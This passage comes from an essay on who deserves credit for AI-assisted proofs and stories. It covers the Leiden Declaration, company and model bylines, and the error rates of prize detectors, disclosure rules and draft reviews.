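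Torres describes a similar allegation about one of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun of Dresden believe that a proof in group theory drew on their unpublished conversations with ChatGPT. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that critics of that release also accused OpenAI of research misconduct. If true, the two allegations about private sessions would change who deserves credit, but they would not make either proof wrong. Torres quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

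Even credit for being first can depend on the record. Just before Thanksgiving, Anthropic posted a proof that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI posted its own proof a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Both passed the Lean check, and only the posting times show which came out first.

The November 2026 *Quanta Magazine* article "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" describes three ways that mathematicians and companies now credit such results. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans. OpenAI publishes papers under the company's name, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

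The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It came out of a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Human authors must answer for the correctness of a proof and for its citations, even if a model supplied both. This keeps two of the five questions together, because whoever takes credit for a proof is also responsible for its errors. The rule assumes that only persons can take responsibility, but it does not require any view about whether Claude has feelings. It can produce an odd byline if a model finds and writes an entire proof from one prompt, since the human who answers for the proof has done little to earn the credit.

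Signing a proof with a company's name avoids naming a machine as the author, but it does not identify anyone who understood the proof. OpenAI is a legal person, so it can retract a paper or defend a lawsuit, but a reader confused by a step in the proof needs a mathematician to explain it. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, mathematicians opened a shared repository in October 2026 to revise OpenAI's write-ups, which had unclear proofs and incomplete citations. Outsiders are thus doing part of an author's usual work. Crediting the company also assumes that an organisation can deserve credit for a discovery, which people already accept in other fields, as when they credit a laboratory with a vaccine.

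Naming Claude as the author may be the most accurate way to describe what produced the proof. But it leaves open who is responsible for the proof, because Claude can't lose a job or a reputation as a mathematician can. It also invites readers to see Claude as a colleague, though Anthropic sells it as a tool, and *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that nothing can be treated as both. A journal could still adopt the label "author: Claude" as a convention for recording where work came from. This need not imply that Claude has an inner life, just as the law gives standing to ships and trusts without supposing that they think.

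In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a convention of this kind for responsibility, under which advanced robots could be given the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Hundreds of experts objected in an open letter, and later proposals dropped the idea. A robot could pay damages only from money that somebody had set aside for it, so a human or a company would still be funding the compensation.

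The philosopher Neil Levy disputes the premise that authors must be responsible (Levy (2024), in *AI Authorship*). Academic practice gives him some support, since a researcher who dies before publication can remain an author despite being unable to answer questions about the work. But surviving co-authors usually can answer them, and a paper by Claude alone has no co-authors. In February 2026, four theoretical physicists compromised by listing Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author of their paper "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2 (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*). This credits the model's contribution through a person, but Weil has to answer for reasoning that was not his.

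In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes excluding from a paper's merit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. This could make sense for a hiring committee that wants to know what a mathematician can add to the available tools. It fails as a general account of credit, because a proof that took someone three years would lose its merit once a new model could match it. By the same rule, the Nagano poet would deserve no credit for her haiku.

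### Four ways to run a prize

Prize organisers and publishers face the same five questions with less time and weaker evidence. They can judge entries blind, run them through a detector, require writers to disclose their use of AI, or review drafts. If the rules require human work, each method leads to different mistakes.

| Method | What it misses | Whom it may wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judging | Any AI story the judges like | Human entrants who lose to it |
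| Detectors | Fine-tuned or disguised text | Writers of human stories that the detector flags |
| Disclosure rules | Entrants who lie | Honest users of AI, if judges mark them down |
| Review of drafts | Forged records | Writers who keep no drafts |

Blind judging protects writers from prejudice about their names, which would have helped Charlotte Brontë, but it does nothing to enforce a ban on AI. It can also encourage judges to guess from style whether AI wrote a text, and hiding the author's name doesn't remove a bias against a way of writing. Ghosal (2026) argues in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship* that readers have confused AI writing with features of postcolonial melodrama, and sees a cultural bias in this.

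The harm a detector does depends on its error rates and on how many entrants used AI. Suppose that 1% of the Commonwealth prize's 7,806 entries came from a model, and that a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of human stories. It would flag about 70 AI stories and 39 human ones, so more than a third of the accused writers would be innocent. If 20% of the entries came from a model, it would flag about 1,405 AI stories and 31 human ones, so only about 2% of the accused would be innocent. No organiser knows the share of AI entries, so none can tell how many of the accused are innocent.

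Disclosure is less burdensome, but it relies on honesty, and the human premium gives entrants a reason to lie. A single tick box for "used AI" also groups the writer who dictated a letter with the Ana who typed forty words. The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements (Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*). In his own, he states that GPT-5.6 Sol helped him check facts, find words when he knew only the definition, and compile the bibliography, and that he wrote all the prose. Guo wants authors to describe what the tools did without advertising a product. Such statements let a judge distinguish help with spelling from help with the plot.

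Where disclosure is optional, a paper with no AI statement might come from someone who used no AI or from someone who preferred not to mention it. The mathematician Hendrik De Bie opened every new paper in two fields during one week in September 2026, noted whether each had an AI statement and contacted a set of authors (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). If everyone had to make a statement, including those who used no AI, hiding AI use would at least require a lie. In October, mathematicians still had no consensus on disclosure or credit, according to Torres.

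Drafts are the most direct evidence of how a writer worked, and both the Commonwealth and Caine reviews relied on them. But they take a lot of work to examine, and someone who composes in her head, writes on paper and throws the paper away may have none to show. A cheat could also ask a model for rough drafts to go with the finished story, although a convincing file history with weeks of small changes would be harder to fake. An interview helps when drafts are missing or might be faked, but it favours writers who talk well about their work.

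### Judge the work, or ask about its maker?

The case for judging the work alone is that readers receive only the work. A good story doesn't become worse when its author turns out to have used a model, and an organiser who never asks about AI use can't falsely accuse anyone of it. András Juhász argues similarly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should try to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. Griffiths would add that nobody can know what machine writing is worth without reading it.

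But a literary prize recommends a story to readers and also gives a person money and a reputation, partly for what that person achieved. Judges who want to reward an achievement have to know whose it was. The number of entries matters too. A writer may need two months for one story, while a person with a model can produce hundreds in a day, so human stories may soon be a small share of the entries in a contest that ignores how entrants work, even if it judges each one fairly.

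Organisers should therefore decide how much to ask based on the purpose of the award. Anthology editors who want the best ferry story can accept Ana's entry in either case, if their rules allow AI. Organisers of a fellowship that pays for a writer's next two years of work need to know which case is true.

Organisers who need to know whether a person wrote a story can judge its quality first and check its authorship later. Judges could choose a shortlist without names, and the organisers could then ask every writer on it for a statement, an interview and any drafts before announcing anything. Because they would ask everyone, no writer would have to come under suspicion first, and five or ten reviews would take far less work than thousands. Some forgeries would still get through, and a writer without drafts would still have a harder time. But she would be explaining herself in private to people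 who already admired her story, rather than in public after a newspaper had printed a detector's score.
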